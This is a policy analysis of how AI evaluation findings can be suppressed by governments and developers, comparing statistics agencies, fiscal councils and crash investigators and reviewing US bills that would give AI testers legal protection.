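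In December 2025 the institute combined two years of evaluations in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such a report can include results too sensitive to publish individually, and it shows ministers whether a danger is growing. But if it reports only averages, it can hide the developer that most needs to act, such as one whose safeguards weakened while the average improved.

Readers can't tell from a list of publications what the institute withheld. The institute's 19 posts might cover nearly all its important findings or only a small share of them, because readers don't know how many there were in total.

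It is not publicly clear who gives final approval for these reports. When the government founded the institute, it promised to share findings "appropriately" without saying who would decide. English law generally treats a decision by a ministry's officials as their minister's own, a principle the Court of Appeal set out in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). So even if the institute's director approves every report, a minister could lawfully take over the decision.

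Britain has written rules for publishing some other government research. Under the protocol for social research, departments are supposed to publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. A study of how chatbots influence voters might fall under it, but a test of a model's hacking skills would not. The institute therefore seems to publish regularly only by convention, and a future minister could end the practice much as the White House interrupted the American reports.

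### Good reasons to wait, and how long they last

Some findings should stay secret temporarily, and a few details permanently. But a minister can also claim that secrecy is needed in order to hide an embarrassing result, so a publication rule has to limit what officials can withhold and for how long.

| Reason | What to hold back | What can usually come out | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
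| Dangerous detail | Working prompts, laboratory steps, attack code | The conclusion and how large the effect was | Possibly never |
| Unpatched flaw | The method of attack | How often the safeguards failed | When the developer fixes it, or after a fixed period |
| Classified method | The test design and the intelligence behind it | A broad rating | When a reviewer finds that it no longer needs protection |

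An evaluation body can usually publish its conclusion even when the details are too dangerous to release. In October 2026 the UK institute reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of biological AI models works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it. Policymakers can learn about this weakness without anyone being given instructions for causing harm.

Waiting for a repair before publishing makes sense when a company runs the model on its own computers and can fix it for all users at once. It makes less sense when people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't recall those copies. Warning users early may then matter more than giving the developer time.

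The classification of methods is harder for outsiders to judge. The presidential order that has governed American classification since 2009 forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. This is a good rule, but it applies only when someone classifies a document. The reported instruction of June 2026 seems to have classified nothing. Officials told an unclassified testing unit not to publish, so the limits on classification did not apply.

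A journalist could request an unpublished assessment under the Freedom of Information Act. But the act lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice, so an official who wanted to keep a report private would have a reason to stop the testers from finishing it.

### Rules that limit delay

A better arrangement would require the testers to publish each finding unless an official gave a written reason, from a short list, for withholding a particular part. Officials could then no longer stop a report by doing nothing, as they can under the present arrangements.

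The duty also needs a time limit. Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, sent a report on Russia to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on October 17, 2019. By law, he could require the committee to remove passages that would harm the intelligence agencies' work, but he had no deadline for deciding. He cleared the report on December 13, the day after he won a general election. A new committee then took months to form, and the public first read the report on July 21, 2020.

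The law governing an evaluator could allow 30 days for a security check and up to 90 days to fix a problem, after which the finding would be published unless someone independent agreed to an extension. The clock should start when the testers finish their analysis rather than when the "final version" is ready, because an official might be able to delay that version. A limit that officials could renew by themselves would do little to prevent delay, since six 30-day renewals would hold a report back past most elections and product launches.

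The same British committee must state in each report whether it has left anything out for security reasons. An AI evaluator could give a similar notice when it withholds a whole finding. Naming the model might show attackers where to look, so the evaluator could publish totals instead. For example, it might disclose that it tested 14 models in six months, published nine findings and withheld five, three of them until developers repaired a flaw. Journalists would know the five existed, and members of Parliament could ask about them in private.

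An outside reviewer with security clearance could check whether the reasons for a delay were genuine. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government, already reads secret papers and reports on how ministers use their powers. A reviewer for AI findings would need technical help and the power to order publication, or at least to tell a legislative committee that a delay was unjustified. Otherwise the minister could ignore the reviewer's advice and keep the finding secret. The reviewer should not be paid by the developer or come from the office that asked for the delay.

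### Scientific integrity policies in the United States

For more than a decade, American agencies have had written policies against political interference in research. Under President Biden, the White House told agencies to strengthen those policies and to put scientific integrity under a senior career official, who would normally stay when the administration changes.

President Trump revised this system in May 2025 with the order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Until agencies wrote new integrity policies, the order put them back on those in force the day before Biden took office. It also requires each agency head to make a "senior appointee" responsible for judging alleged violations. Such an appointee typically owes the job to the administration in power, so if a tester complained that the White House had suppressed a finding, someone the White House had chosen could judge the complaint.

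Parts of the order favour publication. Its standards for good science include transparency, openness about error and acceptance of negative results. Agencies are also supposed to release the data and analysis behind scientific information that will clearly affect important public policies or private decisions. An assessment of a leading AI model could well qualify. But the order gives nobody a right to sue, and Kratsios's office wrote the guidance for carrying it out. Budd's letter about the halt was addressed to Kratsios too.

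A 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications is more specific. It bars officials who review basic or applied research before release from refusing approval because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. A tester at the center could cite this rule against an aide who disliked a result. But the rule excludes communications that also deal with policy, and the aide would probably reply that a model assessment is one of these. The testers could strengthen their position by putting measurements and recommendations in separate documents. Even then, the rule binds only the department's own reviewers, and a commerce secretary can rewrite it.

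### The European Union's qualified alerts

European law lets scientists report a danger without their superiors' approval. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission selects them, but they must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone on their tasks.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the act's conditions for the most heavily regulated class. The alert has to explain the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model itself, after informing a board of representatives from the member states.

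Unlike testers in London and Washington, the experts can issue a written alert about a risk even when a Commission official would rather not hear about it. The official can't block the alert, which makes it harder to claim ignorance later. The panel needs only reason to suspect a risk, so it can issue an alert before anyone has finished a full evaluation.

The Commission still controls what happens after an alert. The act lets it investigate but does not require it to, and the alert goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Confidentiality rules also bind the experts, so they could not publish an alert that the Commission had ignored. A member state's representative on the board might ask about the alert, but only after learning that it existed. British or American legislators who copied the idea could let the evaluator's scientists send the same alert to a legislative committee, which has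 no stake in a product launch and can demand an answer from the minister.

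## What happened to statistics offices, fiscal councils and accident investigators

Government AI evaluators have existed for only three years, which is too short to show whether legal protection works. Statistics offices, accident investigators and fiscal councils (public bodies that make or check official budget forecasts) have published unwelcome findings for much longer. Politicians have put pressure on those with strong legal protection as well as those with very little.

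### British statistics and the minister's early look

The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* took Britain's official statistics out of ministers' direct control. It created a Statistics Board with its own legal identity, now known as the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and reports to Parliament. Under a code of practice written by the authority, statisticians normally announce the exact date of a release four weeks ahead, so a minister who wanted to hold back bad unemployment figures until after an election would have to override a date already made public.

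Ministers kept control of pre-release access to statistics. Section 11 of the 2007 act bars the authority from covering it in its code. Cabinet Office ministers and the devolved governments set the rules, and the authority can only check that statisticians follow them, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access*. An order from 2008 generally allows selected ministers and officials to see figures up to 24 hours early. This gives them time to prepare a flattering explanation of the figures, though they can't change them. A House of Commons committee wanted the authority to take over the rules and to cut access to a few people and a few hours, according to Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics*, but the government did not hand over control.

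The order set a maximum for early access but did not oblige anyone to share figures, so in July 2017 John Pullinger, the head of the ONS, ended most early access to its figures. *Drift Begone!*, by Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe, compares currency trading before and after the change. The pound had tended to move in the right direction shortly before a release, as if some traders already knew the figure, but this stopped after the change. Ministries that produce their own statistics can still show ministers the figures a day early.

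The UK Statistics Authority can publicly correct politicians. In September 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson about his claim that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week by leaving the European Union, calling the claim "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson disputed the letter and remained foreign secretary, but journalists now had an official source to quote against him. They would not have one if a minister misquoted an AI finding and the testers' own ministry told the testers to stay quiet.

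### How American statisticians' duties became law

The United States has 13 principal statistical agencies, most of them inside the departments whose policies they help to measure. In 2014 the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, instructed them in *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* to produce relevant and timely statistics, to be accurate, to be objective and to keep survey answers confidential. Congress put the same four duties into a statute in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*. In October 2024 the budget office issued the Trust Regulation, which covers these duties and how parent departments should support their statisticians.

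The agencies' founding laws are much less consistent. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2024) examined ten aspects of the agencies' independence, including control over methods, publications, hiring and direct contact with Congress. Five of the 13 agencies had no statute specifically authorising them. The founding laws of at least three others gave some control to someone else. The director of the Census Bureau, for example, has only the powers that the commerce secretary delegates. The head of transportation statistics has a "significant role" in allocating the bureau's budget, but another official could have more say.

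Erica Groshen, a former labour statistics commissioner, compares statutes to bones and other protections, such as written agreements with the parent department, to muscles. If those other protections are strong, they can make up for weak statutes. The association agreed that the agencies still produced trustworthy data in 2024, but thought they remained exposed to political meddling and wanted Congress to protect them all by statute.

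A year later, the association's researchers found that the written safeguards had hardly changed but the agencies had become much weaker. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the administration dismissed all but three employees of the education statistics agency, which had about 100 the year before. The 2024 regulation requiring departments to support their statisticians did not prevent the dismissals. The researchers had also replaced the term "professional autonomy" with "statistical integrity safeguards" because administrations of both parties were sensitive about the word "autonomy".

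Their report describes a case very similar to the softening of AI findings that critics of the US center fear. In May 2025 an Agriculture Department agency was due to publish a forecast of farm trade. It came out four days late, without language about the effects of tariffs. According to Politico, the department had held it up because of concerns about the larger trade deficit it predicted. The researchers call this a possible case of improper influence. The missing language was part of the explanation for the forecast, and an AI evaluator's findings depend heavily on explanation.

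### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the American economy had added just over 70,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Within hours President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of faking the numbers.

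McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, but the statute lets the president end the term early. She could hardly have done what he accused her of, because the commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, as the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage BLS Commissioner Firing* (2025) points out.

The bureau kept publishing bad news. Its next report showed only 22,000 new jobs (Zahn, 2025, *Hiring slowdown continues in 1st jobs report since Trump fired commissioner*). In August 2026 it announced its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. Mutikani (2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*) writes that there has been no evidence of manipulation. On December 4, 2026, the bureau reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November,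 when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

The figures probably survived because of how the bureau produces them. The commissioner is the only political appointee among about 2,000 staff (Smith, *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*). Career staff follow a published method, so a new commissioner who wanted a better number would need many of them to cooperate. The bureau also checks its survey every year against tax records that cover nearly all employers, so a false figure would create a mismatch that somebody would have to explain within about a year.

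The release calendar helped too, because the bureau publishes the date and time of each jobs report long in advance and a missing report would be news within minutes. The president's economic advisers see the main figures the day before, and officials are supposed to stay silent until after the release. In June 2018, about an hour before a strong report, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. Bond yields rose at once because traders guessed that he would not have mentioned a bad report, though he had not revealed or altered any figures.

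The Senate limited Trump's choice of a successor. He first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, and withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate then confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the bureau would announce it beforehand.

Shortages of money and staff did more measurable damage than the dismissal. The bureau could not collect its household survey during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, so it published no unemployment rate for October, the first month it had ever missed. It had already dropped about 350 price indexes because it lacked resources. At the start of 2026, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant. According to Bowen and colleagues, the share of Americans who tended to trust federal statistics fell from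 57 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent in September, but the poll can't show how much of this was due to the dismissal.

Protection for career staff could also weaken. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen fears the category will include statisticians. If so, the people who produce the figures could become almost as easy to dismiss as the commissioner.

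### Greece and Argentina

Andreas Georgiou published accurate deficit figures as head of Greece's statistics office, and a court convicted him partly because of how the office's new independence law divided responsibility. The Greek parliament made the office independent in March 2010, after Greece had greatly understated its deficits for years. Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund, became its head that August. In November the office raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 percent of national income. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the new figure without reservations.

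Some Greek politicians and a member of the office's own board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Prosecutors pursued him for years. Courts eventually dropped the most serious charge, but in 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for publishing the figures without first putting them to a vote of the board, and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The European code of practice, however, makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for methods and for the content of releases. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing on a question of EU law.

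The deficit figure stood, but the next head of the Greek statistics office knew that publishing one could lead to prosecution. The issue of board approval had given prosecutors a case against an accurate report, even though such approval might look like an extra safeguard. A law that protects an AI evaluator should therefore state who has the final say over a finding.

Argentina is an example of a government taking control of the people who produce its statistics. In early 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and published inflation soon fell well below what shoppers experienced. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected online supermarket prices in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. The inflation rates he calculated were close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina his rate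 was nearly three times the official one.

Argentina's government could not hide the difference between official and actual inflation because anyone could look up the price of milk. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a government's test of an unreleased AI model.

### Fiscal councils and optimistic forecasts

Governments like to forecast small deficits, since a favourable forecast lets them promise more spending or lower taxes. Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what later happened. On average, the forecasts overstated the budget balance by 0.2 percent of national income one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. In an economy of £3 trillion, the three-year error would be £45 billion.

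Frankel found much less over-optimism in official forecasts in Chile, where independent panels of experts estimate the long-run price of copper and the economy's trend growth. The finance ministry still writes the budget, but it can't improve the outlook by assuming a high copper price. A similar arrangement for AI evaluation would let a minister ask for a test but leave the testers to choose the method.

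Studies of Europe had similar findings. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found that governments made especially optimistic forecasts when their deficits already exceeded the EU's limit of 3 percent of national income. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that EU countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and kept to their budget rules more often. These are correlations, and a government that already wanted honest forecasts would be more likely to set up a council, so some of the difference may have existed without the councils.

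Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has unusually strong legal protection. A 2011 act gives it "complete discretion" over how it does its work, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs. The chancellor, the finance minister, can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a House of Commons committee.

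The chancellor could still choose when the OBR produced a forecast. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without one, although the office had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, and within days the Bank of England had to buy some to calm the market. The missing forecast was only one cause of the panic. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that requires the OBR to assess any very large package of tax or spending measures, even if the chancellor has not asked for a forecast.

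The right to information also had a weakness. In October 2024 the OBR reported that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets when the OBR was preparing its March forecast. The act entitled the OBR to the figures, but it had not known to ask for them. AI testers with a legal right to a developer's documents would likewise not know to ask about a failure that only the developer had noticed.

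Legal protection kept ministers from writing the OBR's forecasts, but the OBR still made mistakes of its own. For years it predicted a recovery in British productivity that did not happen.

### Accident investigators

Air crash investigation is more like AI testing than statistical work is. Each crash is different, so investigators have to decide what to examine and what the evidence means. They usually cannot order anyone to act on their conclusions, and they depend on the manufacturer to explain how the aircraft works.

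The US National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 as part of the transport department. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The department's aviation regulator issued no binding order and left improvements to the manufacturer. In March 1974 a similar door failed near Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board. Later that year Congress passed a law separating the board from the department from 1975, saying that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" of the agencies they might criticise. This made it easier for the board to criticise the regulator, though the regulator could still ignore its recommendations.

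Manufacturers take part in the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigations as "parties". They supply engineers and documents and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board can also compel companies to hand over evidence, and courts can't use its reports in claims for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist. In June 2024, after Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of an investigation into a door panel that came off one of its aircraft, the board cut off the company's access to the investigation's records. An AI evaluator that punished a developer this way could lose access to the next model.

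The US National Transportation Safety Board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. The law allows the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, though the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* may have weakened that protection. Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

A crash had already tested the board's independence that January, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The next day Trump suggested that diversity policies at the aviation regulator were to blame. The board declined to speculate, and a year later it found that a central cause was the regulator's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The president's explanation did not become the official one, but one dismissal and one investigation are too little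 to show how the board would fare under sustained pressure.

England's health investigators gained statutory protection and soon faced a merger. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch started work in 2017 as part of a body that ran the health service it investigated. In October 2023 it became a separate statutory body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, with powers to enter premises and demand documents. The law also generally forbids it to disclose what staff tell it, so that a nurse can admit a mistake without giving evidence to an employer.

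In July 2025, 21 months later, a review for the government recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, and ministers accepted. The review wanted fewer overlapping organisations and proposed keeping the investigators as a distinct branch. But they might then have to investigate a failure that the commission itself should have caught. The body exists by statute, so ministers need Parliament's approval to abolish it, which gives opponents time to argue. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute changed ministries in July 2026 without a vote.

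### How researchers score independence

Researchers who try to measure whether legal protection works across many bodies usually start by turning the written rules into a score. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the laws governing central banks in 72 countries, rating 16 legal features from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, a four-year term scored 0.25, and a term the government could end at will scored 0. They then weighted the ratings so that half the total depended on legal limits on lending to the government.

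In richer countries, higher legal independence scores were associated with lower inflation. In developing countries they were not, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed often. A governor who has a legally protected term but leaves after every election is not very independent, which turnover reflects and the legal score does not. By that measure, the US center's three heads between April and July 2026 are a bad sign, even allowing for the short period.

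Gilardi adapted the method to regulators. His index gives equal weight to five groups of questions, on the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Hanretty and Koop (2012) objected that such weights are arbitrary. They used a statistical model, like those examiners use to tell hard questions from easy ones, to estimate how strongly each legal rule indicates an agency's overall formal independence.

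The scores are only a rough guide to actual independence. Maggetti (2007) studied 16 European regulators and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Vermeule later concluded the same about protection from dismissal. But Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice.

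Appointments may explain part of the disagreement. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments at regulators in 16 West European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more formal independence. A minister who can't give orders to an agency has more reason to put an ally in charge of it. A law that bars ministers from instructing an AI evaluator but lets them choose its director could likewise make the appointment of allies more likely.

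An average score can also hide a fatal gap. Suppose an evaluator scores 1 for its director, budget, methods and access to models, and 0 for publication. Its average is a high 0.8, yet a minister can stop every report. The OBR would have scored well in 2022, but the law had left Kwarteng one power, to decide when it produced forecasts, and he used it to announce his mini-budget without one.

### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

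The Bureau of Labor Statistics is the most encouraging case, but much of what protected its figures has no equivalent in AI testing.

| Feature | Monthly jobs figures | Air crash investigation | Test of an unreleased AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Published, with changes announced ahead | Differs by crash, within established practice | Changes with each generation of models |
| Timing | Fixed calendar | No fixed date, but the crash is public | Usually set by the developer's launch |
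| Access to evidence | Large sample of employers | Legal power to compel | Developer's consent, except under EU law |
| Outside check | Tax records and private surveys | Wreckage, recordings and other experts | Little before release |

AI testers have no fixed method to cite when someone presses them to change a result. A labour statistician who receives an improper request can reply that the figure comes from a formula and that anybody who changes it will have to explain why. An AI tester has to decide how many attempts to make, which tools to give the model and whether an old test has become too easy, so a supervisor can ask for a different choice and call it a scientific improvement. Evaluators could write down their methods before each test and publish later changes, but they would still have to adapt when a model did something unexpected.

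AI findings also don't form a regular series, so a secret test doesn't leave a visible gap as the missing unemployment rate for October 2025 did. An evaluator could promise a report within a fixed number of days after each major model's release, so journalists would know when to expect one. This would work less well for models that developers keep to themselves or share only with selected partners.

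Voluntary access weakens an AI evaluator more than it weakens a statistics office. Most American employers can refuse to answer the monthly jobs survey, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks more than 100,000 of them, so no single company can damage the result by refusing or use the threat of refusal to get a better number. An AI evaluator depends on perhaps half a dozen important developers, and if one withdraws, the evaluator may know nothing about the most capable model in the world.

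Crash investigators depend on a few manufacturers in a similar way, but they have legal powers to overcome this. Everyone also knows when a crash has happened, and grieving families and nervous passengers want an explanation. AI testers try to find dangers before anyone is hurt, so if a minister shelves their report, there may be no families asking for it.

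## Proposals for legal protection, tested on one unwelcome finding

Several bills in Congress would write the US center into law or create other examiners with stronger powers. Most of their clauses list subjects to study, and only a few affect who could suppress a report. Those few matter most when a finding embarrasses both the developer and the government.

### The American bills

The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with four colleagues on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. It would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The text makes no provision for the existing office's staff, although Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)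 describes the bill as putting that office into law.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the commerce secretary appoint the center's director. The director needs relevant experience, but the bill sets no term and no grounds for dismissal, so the secretary could probably replace a director at any time. The bill does not stop cabinet secretaries from directing the center's methods or conclusions, and it requires the director to consult the White House science office, three departments and the intelligence agencies.

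The director may publish assessments "as the Director determines appropriate". This wording helps a little, because an official who ordered a halt like that of June 2026 would be taking over a decision Congress had given to the director. But a director who published nothing would break no rule. The center would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer had supplied, and journalists could not obtain that material under the Freedom of Information Act.

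Unlike the bill Obernolte first introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the committee's text requires the center's publications to go through the internal review NIST's laboratories use, as far as the director finds this practicable. Review by fellow scientists could protect a finding from an aide's edits, but it could also delay its publication. The committee's text also drops a duty to publish standards and guidelines, and it gives the White House science adviser and the director of national intelligence a part in defining which AI systems the center covers. The committee then adopted three amendments, none of which concerned the director's position or publication. They covered AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and the automation of AI research.

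In early June Obernolte had put forward a much larger draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for the center for three years, compared with $20 million a year in H.R. 9363. The director could also charge fees to large developers and private auditors, and spend the income without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. The director would write the center's annual report to Congress, a job that H.R. 9363 gives to the commerce secretary. The draft has a clause on summaries of private audits but none on publishing the center's own evaluations.

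DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft's provisions on the center to a longstanding bipartisan bill. The House science committee approved a bill for an AI center in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, but the bill did not become law.

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers hire licensed private assessors, give them access to unredacted records and staff, and accept a report at least every six months. The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary to license the assessors.

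The June draft gave this job to the center. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, moving it elsewhere would strengthen the case for protecting the center's director from dismissal. H.R. 9363 already denies the center any regulatory power, but it doesn't give the director that protection.

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, relies on the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the company could generally release it only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

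None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to start again. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, reports that Obernolte hoped to pass his summer bill before that date, and its account of the bill's funding matches the June draft. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte.

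The new Democratic majorities will make it easier to pass a bill, but they are too small to override a presidential veto on their own. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 more senators.

### Proposals from outside Congress

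In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body for advanced AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and the federal securities regulator supervises. Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept the general form in their Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, but worry about who would pay for it. They compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated were paying them.

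Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so two of the three have seen government testing from the inside. They propose separating three jobs. Neutral funders would pay for the work of defining "safe", companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. Each agreement would link a company's funding with access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. The evaluator would also decide from the start which results go into a public rating, which stay confidential to the company and which are classified.

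*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August, would give federal examiners the power to test the largest developers' models and inspect their safety practices, whether or not the companies agreed. The law would list the risks to examine, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a regulator could add to the list but not shorten it. Examiners would rotate, and rules would limit their moves to and from jobs at the companies. The blueprint leaves open which department would house the examiners and does not cover who would appoint or dismiss their head.

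The UK institute still has no act of its own, so there is less legal text to examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed law on compulsory access would address only one of the points at which someone can stop a finding.

| Proposal | Director | Direction by ministers | Money | Access | Developer's information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Commerce secretary appoints; no term or dismissal rule | No ban; duty to consult White House and agencies | $20 million a year | Voluntary | Needs developer's consent to publish | Director may publish |
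| Draft Great American AI Act | Same | No ban; duty to consult extends to test methods | $100 million a year, plus optional fees | No power to compel | Same | Summaries of private audits only |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary appoints the under secretary | Assessors must be independent of the AI industry | Developers pay assessors and registration fees | Compulsory for largest developers | Developer may redact, with reasons | Developers publish risk reports |
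| Nguyen and colleagues | Not covered | Government may inform tests but not write them | Neutral money for standards; industry money for tools | Tied to companies' funding | Confidential tier | Unclassified ratings |
| ARI | Not covered | Regulator uses independent judgement; no rule on ministers | Dedicated, amount open | Compulsory | Research filings confidential | Results with each public release; yearly summaries |
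| UK institute today | No statutory protection | No ban | £66 million a year, through a ministry | Voluntary | Duty of confidence | By convention |

The table omits ownership of the test records because none of the proposals settles it. Under the two center bills, an access agreement would still determine whether testers could keep their transcripts after a dispute.

### One finding, seven days before launch

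Suppose the US center is testing an American company's new flagship model a week before its release. In 9 of 30 attempts, testers get past the model's safeguards and obtain usable help with a biological weapon. The company wants to keep its launch date, and the commerce secretary has promised to speak at the launch. Both want the finding kept quiet, but neither plans to falsify anything.

If H.R. 9363 were law, the company could end its voluntary agreement on the first day, which would stop further tests. Only the company and the center would know the agreement had ended. The testers would still have the results of their 30 attempts, but they couldn't check whether a quick repair works, and the company could call the finding preliminary.

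On the second day the director consults other agencies, as the bill requires. A White House official suggests another 100 attempts before anyone draws a conclusion. That would be good science, but there isn't time. The suggestion isn't binding, but the director knows that the secretary can replace him. The bill requires the annual report to Congress to include information about these consultations, but the secretary writes that report, and it can arrive as late as 90 days after the president's budget. Legislators might read a vague sentence about the matter months after the launch.

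The director's best option is to warn the rest of the government. H.R. 9363 lets him send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, so the secretary can't keep the finding inside the department. This is a real improvement, given how often the administration passed over the center in summer 2026. But the bill gives the director no similar route to Congress. If the president's advisers also want to keep the finding quiet, the law requires no further disclosure, and the public still won't know about it.

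On the fourth day the director decides to publish. The company's lawyers object that the model and its answers are information the company supplied, so the center needs the company's consent. The center can reply that the failure rate is its own measurement. The lawyers also argue that the bill's publication clause names evaluations under one paragraph, while voluntary testing agreements appear in another. The center can answer that the test is also an evaluation of an American system, which the clause covers. The center would probably win both arguments, but is unlikely to do so before the launch.

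The secretary has simpler methods. He can ask the director to let NIST's internal review run its normal course, which may take more than three days. He can also ask for the director's resignation. The public would hear about the resignation but not necessarily the reason, as with Collin Burns in April 2026. The model then goes on sale on time. The law has barely raised the cost of suppressing the finding (C in the earlier formula), because nobody has broken a rule.

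The draft Great American AI Act would slightly change how this case ends. The director could describe the failure in their own report to Congress, and the fee income would make it harder to punish the center through its budget. But the report would still come after the launch, and the secretary could appoint a more cautious director before the report was due.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor might find the failure instead. It would have to send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. In this case, though, both recipients want the finding kept quiet. Two other provisions in the bill offer better protection. The lead assessor must sign a statement that the report omits nothing material, and so takes a personal risk by softening it. State attorneys general, some of whom will belong to the other party, can also opt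 in to receive some of the reports.

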